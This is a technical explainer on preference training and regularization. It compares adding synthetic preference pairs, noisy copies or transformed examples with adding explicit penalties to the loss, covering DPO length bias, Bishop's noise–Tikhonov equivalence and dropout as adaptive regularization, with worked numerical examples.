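# When adding synthetic preference pairs equals an explicit penalty, and when it does not

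## Preference pairs, margins and penalties

In preference training, a stage of language model development, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, mark the better response in each pair, and adjust the model until it tends to favour the better ones. The data usually contain unintended patterns, such as a slight excess of long answers among the winners, and the model learns these along with whatever makes an answer good. A developer can add synthetic pairs in which the unwanted pattern no longer predicts the winner, or add a penalty on the unwanted behaviour to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. These two remedies are mathematically equivalent under some conditions and only similar under others.

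Answer length is the standard example. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) describes models of 2.8 billion parameters trained on two public datasets of human comparisons. The average length was 79.6 for preferred answers and 75.7 for rejected ones in the dialogue dataset, and 37.9 and 35.2 in the summarization dataset. The trained models nevertheless wrote answers about twice as long on average. A developer could respond by writing pairs of answers with the same content at different lengths and adding each pair twice, once with the longer answer marked as better and once with the shorter. The developer could instead leave the data unchanged and add a term to the loss that grows with the model's reliance on length. When are these two methods equivalent?

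Current reward models, which score responses, still show length bias, but some now favour shorter answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions, each with a concise correct answer, a padded correct answer and a wrong answer. All five showed a length-related bias. An older model favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalized padding and could prefer a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one. Editing the data can evidently overcorrect, so it is useful to know how strongly an added pair shifts a model's scores, and in which direction.

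### The logistic loss

A *strict pair* consists of two responses to one prompt, one of them marked as better. A *tie* is a pair of equally good responses, and a *near-tie* is a pair of almost equally good ones. A *balanced tie* is a tie included in the training set with both labels at equal weight, like the length pairs above.

Most preference training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a number r, its reward, and sets the probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 at

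P(1 beats 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The probability of a preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards, called the *margin*, m. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A margin of 0 means even odds, and a margin of 2 means a probability of about 0.88.

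For a strict pair, let the margin m be the reward of the better response minus the reward of the other. Training then minimizes the logistic loss, −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at 2 and 2.13 at −2. The slope of the loss is −(1 − σ(m)), which is −½ at a margin of 0 and approaches 0 as the margin grows but never reaches it. A strict pair therefore always pushes its margin upward, but more weakly as the margin grows. The second derivative of the loss, its *curvature*, is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). It is ¼ at a margin of 0, about 0.10 at 2 and below 0.02 at 4. Curvature determines how strongly the loss resists a change in the model, and much of the argument about ties depends on it.

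### RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the logistic loss to train a separate reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per response. A further round of training then adjusts the language model itself to earn high reward. Since the reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data, developers hold the language model near a fixed *reference model*, normally the model as it stood before preference training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as maximizing

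E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt and y a response that the trained model π generates. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the trained model's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they part. The number β sets the strength of this *KL penalty*.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the separate reward model is dispensable. The objective has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the total is one:

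π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response. But Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, and it drops out on subtracting the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The part that remains, β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], is the *implicit reward*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts it into the logistic loss and trains the language model on the pairs directly, with the margin

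m = β log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)],

where y₁ is the preferred response.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) emphasizes that this margin compares the responses' probability ratios to the reference model, not their raw probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10, and the trained model gives them 0.20 and 0.15. The first response is still more likely, but the second has the higher implicit reward. A margin of zero means that the trained model has kept the reference model's odds between two responses, not that the responses are equally likely, and those odds may already favour the longer answer.

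DPO is somewhat weaker than reinforcement learning in most comparisons, but Lambert reports that developers still use it and related methods extensively because they are simple. Most popular DPO datasets are synthetic in a broader sense than the one above, in that a strong model judges the outputs of other models. Such judges tend to favour longer outputs, so synthetic data can introduce length bias as well as reduce it.

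### Models with fixed features

The relation between pairs and penalties is clearest in a *log-linear policy*, where "policy" means a model that generates responses. The model represents each response y to a prompt x by fixed features φ(x, y), such as its length, accuracy and agreement with the user, and gives it a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(x, y)). Here θ·φ is a weighted sum of the features, and training changes only the weights θ.

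Take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two responses. The normalizing constants cancel and leave θ·Δφ, where the *feature difference* Δφ is the features of the preferred response minus those of the other. If the reference model has the same form with weights θ_ref, its log ratio is θ_ref·Δφ. Subtracting one from the other and multiplying by β gives the DPO margin:

m = β(θ − θ_ref)·Δφ.

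With this margin, the DPO loss is the ordinary logistic regression loss. The inputs are the feature differences scaled by β, and the coefficients are the changes in the weights. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, prove a reduction of this kind both for log-linear DPO and for RLHF with a reward that is linear in fixed features. Much of the theory of logistic regression therefore applies to both.

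*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) divides the features of such a model into *causal features*, which determine how good a response is, and *spurious features*, which only correlate with quality in the training data. The paper makes this division precise by assuming that human preferences are invariant to changes in a response's spurious features when its causal features are held fixed. On this assumption, the correct weight on a spurious feature is zero. The paper studies a method called tie training, which adds tied pairs whose responses differ in spurious features.

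Length fits the assumption imperfectly because some questions need long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which balancing the data by length weakened the link between reward and length, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response. A developer has to judge whether a feature is spurious for the task before choosing either pairs or a penalty.

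### What a penalty does

An *explicit penalty* is a term in the loss that depends on the model and not on any added label. The textbook example is ridge regression, here with a single weight w. Given inputs xᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, it minimizes

Σ(yᵢ − w xᵢ)² + λw², with the solution w = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + λ).

Suppose Σxᵢyᵢ = 20 and Σxᵢ² = 10. Without the penalty, w is 2, and with λ = 10 it is 1. If Σxᵢyᵢ were only 5, the same penalty would reduce w from 0.5 to 0.25. Ridge shrinks the weight by the same proportion whatever the value of Σxᵢyᵢ, and never reverses its sign. The penalty λw² adds curvature, with zero slope at w = 0 and an equal upward curve on both sides. In logistic regression, this curvature can determine whether a solution exists. When some combination of features predicts every label correctly, the unpenalized weights grow without bound, and Hastie (2020) notes in *Ridge Regularization*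 that a small ridge penalty resolves the problem.

The length penalty of Park and colleagues works differently. They subtract α times the length of a response from its reward in the RLHF objective, and the DPO derivation then yields the loss −log σ(m + α·Δlength), where Δlength is the length of the preferred response minus that of the other. If length is one of the fixed features of a log-linear policy, the new term combines with the existing length term and shifts the minimizing length weight down by α/β from the one DPO would have found. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.002, the shift is 0.02. A weight that DPO would have raised by 0.03 now rises by 0.01, but one that DPO would have raised by 0.01 falls by 0.01, and the model comes to favour shorter responses.

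The shift worked well for Park and colleagues. Their models' answers stayed much closer in length to the starting model's. At equal average length, with GPT-4 as judge, their models won close to 20% more comparisons on dialogue and 15% more on summarization than models trained with a larger β to limit length. A length term and a stronger KL penalty evidently have different effects, even when they produce answers of the same average length.

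*Data augmentation* means enlarging a training set with constructed examples. In Hastie's example, slightly rotated, rescaled or recoloured copies of a photograph of a poodle still show a poodle, so one can add them with the same label. He also shows how to fit a ridge regression with software that has no penalty option. With one weight, it takes a single fake data point with input √λ and outcome 0. Its squared error is (0 − √λ·w)² = λw², which is the ridge penalty. With several weights, it takes one such point on each axis. Fake points drawn at random around the origin reproduce the penalty only approximately, as do randomly perturbed copies of the real data. A classical theorem on noisy inputs extends the result for perturbed copies to nonlinear models.

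### Three strengths of equivalence

Hastie's fake point meets the strictest standard, *the same loss for every model*. The added data and the penalty contribute the same amount to the loss at every value of w, up to a constant, so training is identical at every step. *Synthetic Priors* (Polson and Sokolov, 2026) shows that the principle extends beyond squared error. In logistic regression, imaginary observations at chosen inputs, with a chosen share of successes, contribute exactly the same term to the loss as a certain prior distribution over the weights. That term is a penalty, but it has the shape of the logistic loss rather than λw².

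A weaker standard is *the same loss to second order*. Two terms meet it if, around some point, they have the same slope and the same curvature, though they may separate further away. Around a margin of zero the logistic loss is

−log σ(m) ≈ log 2 − m/2 + m²/8.

At a margin of 1, the quadratic approximation gives a loss of 0.318, close to the true value of 0.313. At a margin of 4, it gives 0.69, the same as at a margin of zero, while the true loss is 0.02. The *local regime* is the range of small margins in which the approximation is accurate. Moya and colleagues assume that nearly all margins lie in this range, which is reasonable early in training but less so once training has raised the margins of strict pairs. Any claim that added pairs amount to a ridge penalty, which is quadratic in the weights, relies on this approximation.

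Two different losses can also have *the same minimizer*. If we replace the ridge term 10w² in the numerical example with the linear term 20w, the solution is still w = 1 when Σxᵢyᵢ = 20. But when Σxᵢyᵢ = 5, ridge gives w = 0.25 and the linear term gives w = −0.5, so the agreement depends on the dataset. The linear term is a shift, like Park and colleagues' length term. A developer who tunes a penalty and a set of added pairs until the trained models match has shown only that the two minimizers agree on that dataset. The models may not match on new data or if training ends early.

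### Margins and directions

Equivalence also depends on whether the penalty applies to margins or to a direction in the model's weights. A penalty on margins, such as a sum of m² over a list of pairs, depends only on the rewards the model gives the responses in those pairs. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) generalizes ridge to λbᵀQb, a penalty on the weights, where b is the vector of weights and the matrix Q determines how strongly to penalize each direction. Choosing Q = vvᵀ turns this into λ(v·b)², which penalizes the component of b along v but not the components perpendicular to it. A penalty of that form on the length weight affects every pair whose responses differ in length, including pairs that no developer wrote.

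In a log-linear policy, every margin penalty is also a direction penalty along the pair's feature difference Δφ, because m² = β²((θ − θ_ref)·Δφ)². *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) derives that the curvature of the DPO loss is exactly the average over pairs of σ′(m)β²ΔφΔφᵀ, where σ′(m) = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). Each pair therefore contributes curvature only along its own Δφ.

If two responses differ only in length, the margin depends only on the change in the length weight. If one response is both longer and more flattering, by one unit of each feature, the margin is the sum of the changes in the two weights, so it is zero whenever those changes cancel. A model whose length weight has risen by 2 and whose flattery weight has fallen by 2 incurs no penalty on this pair, but it will still favour the longer of two equally flattering answers.

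Even a pair of responses that differ only in length may fail to constrain length in general. *Which Pairs to Compare* notes that a lookup table is the special case of a log-linear policy in which each response has its own feature. In a lookup table, the feature difference of an added pair involves only two entries, so holding its margin at zero does not affect the margin between any two other responses. The pair adds the same function of its margin to the loss as it would in a model with a shared length feature, but the effect carries over to other pairs only when the feature is shared.

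## Why training on noisy inputs penalizes slopes

Suppose a developer makes many copies of each training example, adds a little random noise to each copy's input and leaves the outcome unchanged. A model whose output changes steeply with the input does badly on these copies, because the noise changes its output but not the correct answer. Training therefore favours gentle slopes, as an explicit penalty on slopes would. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) works out how closely the two methods match. Tikhonov regularization is a family of quadratic penalties on a function and its derivatives, and ridge regression is its simplest member.

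### Expanding the loss in the noise

Take a model with a single input x and output f(x), and let the loss be the squared error (f(x) − t)², where t is the outcome. Now replace x by x + ξ, where the noise ξ has mean zero and variance η². For small noise, a Taylor expansion gives

f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξf′(x) + ½ξ²f″(x),

where f′ is the slope of the model's output and f″ its second derivative. Substituting this into the squared error and dropping all powers of ξ above the second gives

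(f(x + ξ) − t)² ≈ (f − t)² + 2ξ(f − t)f′ + ξ²[f′² + (f − t)f″].

The last step is to average over the noise. Since ξ averages to zero, the middle term disappears, and since ξ² averages to η², the result is

average noisy loss ≈ (f − t)² + η²f′² + η²(f − t)f″.

The noise adds a squared-slope term, which is never negative, and a second-derivative term, which can have either sign. Bishop credits this formula to an earlier paper by A. R. Webb on function approximation with neural networks. The journal version of Bishop's paper has an extra factor of ½ in the second-derivative term, but his *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995) gives the two terms equal weight, as here.

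When there are several inputs, each with independent noise of equal variance, f′² becomes the sum of the squared slopes over all inputs. If the noise lies along only one direction, the squared-slope term penalizes only the slope in that direction.

Both terms also have a meaning that does not depend on small noise. The average squared distance of a random quantity from a fixed number t equals the squared distance of its mean from t, plus its variance. Writing f̄(x) for the average of f(x + ξ) over the noise, we get

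average noisy loss = (f̄(x) − t)² + Var f(x + ξ).

For small noise, the variance of the model's output is about η²f′², and the mean output f̄ is about f + ½η²f″, which produces the second-derivative term. Only the variance is an explicit penalty, because it does not depend on the outcome. The other part is the ordinary squared error of f̄, a blurred version of the model.

The blurred version has an exact formula in one kind of network. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, studied networks with one hidden layer whose units respond along a Gaussian cumulative curve. Averaging such a network's output over Gaussian noise is the same as shrinking each hidden unit's weight vector from length ‖w‖ to ‖w‖/√(1 + η²‖w‖²). Small weights hardly change, and no weight vector can be longer than 1/η after shrinking. The shrinking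 resembles a ridge penalty on the weights, but it leaves out the variance part of the loss.

For example, the model f(x) = x² has output 1, slope 2 and second derivative 2 at x = 1. If the noise is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, then η² = 0.01 and the noisy outputs are 1.21 and 0.81.

| Outcome t | Loss without noise | Average loss with noise | Change | Change by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
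| 1 | 0 | 0.0401 | +0.0401 | +0.04 |
| 4 | 9 | 8.9801 | −0.0199 | −0.02 |
| −2 | 9 | 9.1001 | +0.1001 | +0.10 |

When the outcome is 4, noise lowers the loss. The model's output is too low, and because the curve bends upward, noise raises the average output towards the outcome. If the model bent more sharply at this point, noise would lower the loss more. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, warn that if a model's predictions are too high or too low on average, noise may encourage strong curvature instead of smoothness.

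### Why the second-derivative term drops out

Bishop wanted to remove the second-derivative term for two practical reasons. The term has no lower bound, so minimizing the two-term formula directly could drive the formula's value towards minus infinity. Second derivatives of a network also take a lot of computation.

His argument depends on averaging over outcomes. Suppose outcomes of 4 and −2 are equally likely at x = 1. Their mean is 1, which is the model's output, and the two changes in the table average to +0.0401, the same as if the outcome had always been 1. The second-derivative terms cancel even though the model misses every outcome by 3.

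In general, let m(x) be the conditional mean, the average outcome among examples with input x. Averaged over outcomes, the second-derivative term is η²(f − m)f″. Without noise, the model that minimizes the squared error is f = m. The added terms are of order η², so they move the minimizer by an amount of order η². At the new minimum f − m is therefore of order η² and the second-derivative term of order η⁴, while the squared-slope term remains of order η². Bishop drops the smaller term and arrives at

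Σ(f(xᵢ) − tᵢ)² + η²Σf′(xᵢ)².

This requires small noise, because the expansion ignores higher powers of ξ. How small the noise must be depends on the model. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997) showed in *Noise Injection* that the accuracy of the Taylor approximation depends on how smooth the network is over its whole range, not only near the training points.

It also requires a lot of data. Bishop works with a continuous distribution of inputs and outcomes, in which every input has a full range of outcomes to average over, but a real training set usually has one outcome per input. Koistinen and Holmstrom (1991), in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, derived what a flexible network learns from noisy copies of a finite dataset. At each point x, the network approaches an average of the training outcomes, each weighted by how likely the noise is to move its input to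 x. If the noise is narrow compared with the gaps between inputs, the nearest example dominates, so the target is nearly flat around each training input and changes abruptly in between, unlike the smooth curve that a slope penalty would favour. Noise can still help, as it did when Koistinen and Holmstrom fitted a sine curve to 40 noisy observations and ten perturbed copies of each reduced the mean squared error from 0.0218 to 0.0104. However, they perturbed the outcomes as well as the inputs.

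Finally, the model must be flexible enough to match the conditional mean. A straight line fitted to curved data remains too high in some places and too low in others, however many examples there are. Large networks can fail Bishop's conditions in other ways, which a later section covers. For such networks, *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) replaces the averaging argument with the stricter assumption that the network fits every training outcome almost exactly, so that f − t is itself close to zero.

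Bishop concludes that noisy training and the slope penalty have the same minimizer to order η², but this is too strong when the conditional mean m is curved. Suppose m(x) = x² and inputs are spread evenly over a long interval. A flexible model trained on noisy inputs learns the average outcome among copies whose noisy input is x. Their original inputs were x − ξ, so this average is E(x − ξ)² = x² + η². Minimizing the squared error plus η²f′² instead gives f − η²f″ = x², whose solution away from the ends of the interval is x² + 2η². The slope penalty therefore raises the fitted curve twice as much as noise does. The difference comes from the second-derivative term, which the penalty omits. That term is zero when f = m, but it changes as f moves away from m, so it still shifts the minimizer. The minimum values of the two losses agree to order η², but the minimizers agree to that order only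 in special cases, such as a linear conditional mean.

An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, similarly concluded that the penalties from input noise are "related to, but distinct from" those of standard regularization. An also found that weak noise on the outcomes only adds a constant to the loss. For squared error, this is because zero-mean noise on t adds its own variance whatever the model predicts.

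In practice, input noise and an explicit slope penalty can perform almost equally well. Rifai and colleagues trained networks to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The test error was 1.82% without regularization, 1.66% with a ridge penalty on the weights, 1.33% with input noise and 1.31% with a penalty on squared slopes. On a second digit dataset, USPS, noise and the slope penalty both gave 4.85%. Combining the two reduced the error further, to 1.19% on MNIST and 4.6% on USPS. They point out that a slope penalty guarantees flatness only in the immediate neighbourhood of a training point, since a function can be level at the tip of a narrow spike and steep right beside it. Their combined method evaluates the slope penalty at noisy inputs, which also discourages large second derivatives.

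### The penalty for classification

For outcomes of 0 or 1, the output f is usually a probability and the loss is the cross-entropy, −t log f − (1 − t) log(1 − f). The same expansion now produces three terms, two of which contain f − t. Bishop drops these two by the argument above and obtains the penalty

½η² · f′²/(f(1 − f)).

The weight 1/(f(1 − f)) is 4 at a probability of ½ and about 101 at a probability of 0.99, so the penalty appears to fall most heavily on confident predictions. That impression depends on measuring the slope in units of probability. Most classifiers first compute a score s and then set f = σ(s), which makes the slope of the probability f′ = f(1 − f)s′. In terms of the score, the same penalty is

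½η² · σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) · s′².

The weight is now the curvature of the logistic loss, which shrinks as the model grows confident.

### An exact penalty for logistic regression

In logistic regression the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, s = w·x, and this makes the result much cleaner. The loss can be written as

A(s) − ts, where A(s) = log(1 + e^s).

With t = 1 this equals log(1 + e^(−s)), the loss of a strict pair with margin s. The label t appears only in the product ts, which is linear in the input. Zero-mean noise leaves the average of ts unchanged, so its whole effect on the loss of one example is to add

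R = E[A(w·(x + ξ))] − A(w·x).

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derived this label-independent noising penalty for logistic regression and related models. The derivation doesn't use a Taylor expansion or assume that the model has reached a minimum or can represent the conditional mean. Averaged over the noise, the loss on the noisy copies equals the penalized loss for every w, which meets the strictest of the three standards of equivalence. R is never negative because A curves upward, so its average over the noisy scores is at least its value at their mean.

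This result differs from Bishop's because the score is linear. For a general network, expanding A(s) − ts gives the term ½η²[σ(s)(1 − σ(s))s′² + (σ(s) − t)s″], where s′ and s″ are the first and second derivatives of the score. The label t appears only in the part multiplied by s″. A linear score has s″ = 0, so the label drops out everywhere, not just at the minimum.

To see what the penalty looks like, Wager and colleagues approximate it to second order:

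R ≈ ½ σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) · Var(w·ξ).

If each input has independent noise of variance η², the penalty summed over the dataset is ½η²‖w‖² Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the predicted probability for example i. This is a ridge penalty multiplied by the model's total uncertainty, Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Smaller weights or more confident predictions can reduce it, whereas only smaller weights reduce an ordinary ridge penalty.

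An example with one input, x = 1, shows how far the approximation holds. The noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the noisy input is 0 or 2. For comparison, the last column gives the ridge penalty w²/8, which is the approximation with the weight σ(1 − σ) fixed at its maximum of ¼.

| Weight w | Exact penalty R | Approximation with σ(1 − σ) | Ridge penalty w²/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.097 | 0.098 | 0.125 |
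| 2 | 0.229 | 0.210 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.329 | 0.141 | 2.000 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.002 | 12.500 |

At w = 2, the loss rises from 0.127 to 0.356 if the label is 1 and from 2.127 to 2.356 if the label is 0. The increase is 0.229 in both cases because the penalty does not depend on the label. At small weights, the exact penalty, the approximation and the ridge penalty are similar. At large weights, the exact penalty levels off, the approximation falls almost to zero and the ridge penalty keeps growing. A developer who replaced the noise with the approximation or the ridge penalty would therefore train a different model once the weights became large.

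The noise in this example is as large as the input. With milder noise, Wager and colleagues found the approximation generally very accurate, though slightly too high near even odds and too low for very confident predictions. When they trained a classifier on 1,000 newsgroup posts with 22,000 features, the approximation stayed close to the exact penalty for most of the run and got slightly worse towards the end, as the predictions became highly confident.

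Their main interest was dropout, a form of noise that sets each feature to zero with probability δ and divides the surviving features by 1 − δ to preserve the mean. The variance of the noise on a feature is then proportional to the feature's squared value, and the approximate penalty becomes

½ · δ/(1 − δ) · Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ²wⱼ².

A weight wⱼ contributes to this penalty only in examples where feature j is present. Dropout therefore penalizes a large weight on a rare feature only lightly if the model is confident whenever the feature appears. Wager and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 50 informative features, each present in 4% of examples, and 1,000 uninformative features that were always present. On test examples with some informative features present, dropout was 73% accurate and ridge was 66% accurate. Over all test examples, the accuracies were 55% and 53%.

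Since R does not involve labels, one can also estimate it from unlabelled data. Wager and colleagues did so for film reviews and improved on the best published accuracy at the time.

The same algebra applies to a log-linear policy, whose margin is linear in the feature difference, if the noise on that difference averages to zero. Edits to real responses may not meet this condition, and a later section covers them.

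### Linear regression and the number of copies

For linear regression the match with ridge is exact at any noise level. The prediction wx has no second derivative, and squared error is already quadratic, so the expansion has nothing to leave out:

E(t − w(x + ξ))² = (t − wx)² + η²w².

The noise adds a total of nη²w² over n examples, which is the ridge penalty with λ = nη². The noise need not be Gaussian, since only its mean and variance enter the formula. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) describes the same change in terms of the data, where noise of variance τ² adds τ² to the variance of the inputs in every direction.

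Suppose two examples have inputs 1 and 3 and outcomes 2 and 6. Then Σxᵢtᵢ = 20 and Σxᵢ² = 10, so least squares gives w = 2. Replacing each example with two copies, one with its input raised by 1 and one with it lowered by 1, gives inputs 0 and 2 with outcome 2, and inputs 2 and 4 with outcome 6. Least squares on these four points gives w = 40/24, or about 1.67. Ridge on the original data gives the same value, 20/12, when λ = 2 × 1², the number of examples times the squared shift. With shifts of 3, both methods give about 0.71.

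Two copies per example are enough here because they get equal and opposite noise, which has exactly the right mean and variance. Random noise would match that mean and variance only approximately. For example, if it had raised both copies of the second example by 1, the inputs would be 0, 2, 4 and 4, and least squares would give w = 52/36, or about 1.44.

Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, analysed the effect of training on a finite number ℓ of noisy copies of each example. They used a random feature model, a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the output weights. As the number of features grows, the test error of such a model typically falls, rises to a peak and falls again. The peak occurs where the model first has enough features to fit all its training data exactly.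 This takes as many features as examples without noisy copies, and ℓ times as many with them. With fewer features than that, the copies reduced the test error.

A finite set of copies thus differs in kind from an explicit penalty. A model with enough features can fit every copy, including its noise, and reduce its training error to zero. A ridge penalty is zero only when all the weights are zero.

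As ℓ grows, noisy training approaches an ordinary regression with a weighted ridge penalty, which penalizes some directions in the weights more than others, and a new activation function. The activation function is the nonlinear curve that each hidden unit applies to its input, and its change corresponds to the blurring of f into f̄ above. Noise therefore does more than add a penalty, even with unlimited copies. In simulations, between 70 and 180 copies were enough to come close to the limit. The theory relies on a conjecture about the statistics of noisy features, which Dhifallah and Lu supported with simulations but did not prove.

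### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Recent work extends these results to stronger and less regular noise. *Universality of High-Dimensional Logistic Regression and a Novel CGMT under Dependence* (Mallory, Huang and Austern, 2025) studies logistic regression with a fixed number of altered copies per example, when the number of inputs is comparable to the number of examples. It proves that, under certain conditions, the test error depends only on the means and covariances of the data, including the correlations between copies of the same example. The result covers several kinds of alteration, including noise injection.

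Their simulations show that an added penalty does not always help. With 200 examples and 500 inputs, they made copies of the examples by randomly shuffling inputs that were statistically interchangeable. Shuffling all of these inputs reduced the test error substantially, and more copies reduced it further. When they shuffled only 80% of the inputs, the error was about the same as without any copies.

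*Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025) studies dropout on the hidden units of very wide networks, where it behaves like an explicit penalty only in certain limits. In one, the probability of keeping a unit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of units, and the learning rate shrinks faster than 1/n. The paper recommends adding the penalty to the loss directly, since this has the same effect without requiring such small learning rates.

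The most general of the recent results concerns squared error on fixed features. Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, allow any random change to the inputs, however large and whether or not it averages to zero. Let μ(x) be the average of the altered features of an example and Λ their covariance matrix. If the outcomes stay the same, the average loss for a model with weights θ is exactly

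(t − θ·μ(x))² + θᵀΛθ.

This is the same split into a blurred prediction and a variance, written in terms of features. The second term is a ridge penalty of the form λbᵀQb, with Λ as Q. It penalizes each direction in proportion to how much the alterations vary the features along it. If the alterations leave the average features unchanged, this penalty is their only effect. Otherwise, they also change the inputs the model uses to fit the outcomes.

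Morisset and colleagues also derive a formula for the test error. According to this formula, such a penalty improves on ordinary ridge when the alterations vary the features mainly along directions that carry little information about the outcome. If the alterations vary informative directions too strongly, the model's systematic error grows by more than its sensitivity to the training sample falls.

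One test of the formula was to predict a missing 5 × 5 patch of pixels in MNIST images from the remaining pixels. Gaussian noise, random masking and a mixture of the two all improved on plain ridge regression when training images were scarce, mostly by making the fitted model less sensitive to the choice of training images. In a separate simulation, where the model's features could not represent the true relationship, altering the inputs fairly strongly added little systematic error because this mismatch already caused so much.

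## What transformed examples do: averaging, flattening and shifting

Developers usually augment data with chosen transformations instead of pure noise. They rotate photographs, shift recordings in time or reword texts, and keep the original outcome for each new copy. A function f is *invariant* to a transformation g if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x. For example, the correct label of a photograph stays the same when the photograph is rotated slightly, and the developer wants the trained model's output to stay the same too.

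The noise in the previous section averaged to zero, but the changes from a chosen transformation often do not. For example, a program that rewords texts may lengthen most of them. Such a systematic change adds something to the loss that no penalty can reproduce.

### Three effects in a linear model

Take a linear model with output w·x, and suppose a transformation changes the features x to x + d. The change d varies from copy to copy, with mean d̄ and covariance matrix Λ. By Morisset and colleagues' formula from the previous section, the average squared error over the copies is exactly

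E(t − w·(x + d))² = (t − w·(x + d̄))² + wᵀΛw.

The first term does the *averaging* by fitting the model to the outcome using the mean features of the copies. The second does the *flattening* by penalizing variation in the model's output across the copies.

For example, suppose two interchangeable graders score each essay, and a model predicts the final mark from the two scores. An essay with scores 4 and 2 could just as well have scores 2 and 4. Training on both orders gives an average loss of

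(t − 3(w₁ + w₂))² + (w₁ − w₂)².

Averaging replaces both scores with 3, and flattening penalizes only the difference between the weights. Suppose this essay has a mark of 10, and a second essay, with scores 2 and 2, has a mark of 6. Least squares on the original data gives weights of 2 and 1. Training on both orders makes both weights 1.62. Adding the penalty (w₁ − w₂)² to the original loss, without averaging the scores, gives 1.71 and 1.47. Both methods include the same flattening term, but unequal weights still fit the data better unless the scores are averaged.

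The third effect, *shifting*, appears on comparing the averaged term with the original loss:

(t − w·(x + d̄))² = (t − w·x)² − 2(t − w·x)(w·d̄) + (w·d̄)².

The last term is a penalty on the direction d̄. The middle term is first order in the shift and is not a penalty, because it depends on the outcome and can have either sign. If the model's prediction is too low, the middle term lowers the loss when w·d̄ is positive. Unlike a ridge penalty, it can move a weight away from zero.

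Suppose two answers both have a content score of 1 and average length, which we code as 0, and their ratings are 3 and 1. The model predicts the rating as a content weight times the content score plus a length weight times length. If rewording makes each answer one unit longer or one unit shorter equally often, least squares gives a content weight of 2 and a length weight of 0. But if rewording makes the better answer one unit longer and the worse one one unit shorter, the length weight becomes 1, so the augmentation alone teaches the model to favour length, even if the developer keeps the originals in the training set.

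A shift that is the same for every example does less damage if the model has an intercept to absorb it. An intercept in a preference model's reward cannot do this, because any constant in the reward cancels from the margin.

The logistic loss splits in the same way. With A(s) = log(1 + e^s) as before, and s̄ = w·(x + d̄) for the mean score, the average loss over the copies is exactly

[A(s̄) − ts̄] + [E A(w·(x + d)) − A(s̄)].

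The first bracket is the ordinary loss at the mean features. The second is the label-independent penalty that Wager and colleagues derived, now centred on the mean score. To first order, the shift changes the original loss by (σ(s) − t)(w·d̄), where s = w·x, so its effect again depends on the label.

### Added rows with a target of zero

A developer can also penalize a direction exactly without transforming any real example. Hastie's fake points in the first section do this along the axes, and the same method works for any direction v. Adding a row with input √λ·v and target 0 adds the ridge penalty λ(v·w)² to a least-squares loss. An open textbook from eCampusOntario explains that rows along all the axes guarantee a unique solution. A single row may not, because it adds curvature only along v.

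Exercise 3.12 in the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* relates such rows to Yaser Abu-Mostafa's "hints", artificial examples that satisfy a constraint the model should obey. If v is a transformed input minus the original, the row penalizes any difference between the model's outputs on the two, whatever the correct output is. The row's logistic counterpart is a balanced tie, which the next section analyses.

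Transformed copies produce such rows implicitly. For two copies with opposite changes,

(t − w·(x + d))² + (t − w·(x − d))² = 2(t − w·x)² + 2(w·d)²,

so the copies are equivalent to two originals and one row √2·d with target 0. For an original and a single transformed copy,

(t − w·x)² + (t − w·(x + d))² = 2(t − w·(x + d/2))² + ½(w·d)².

This is equivalent to two examples at the midpoint and a row d/√2 with target 0. The penalty is a quarter as strong, and the examples are now shifted by d/2.

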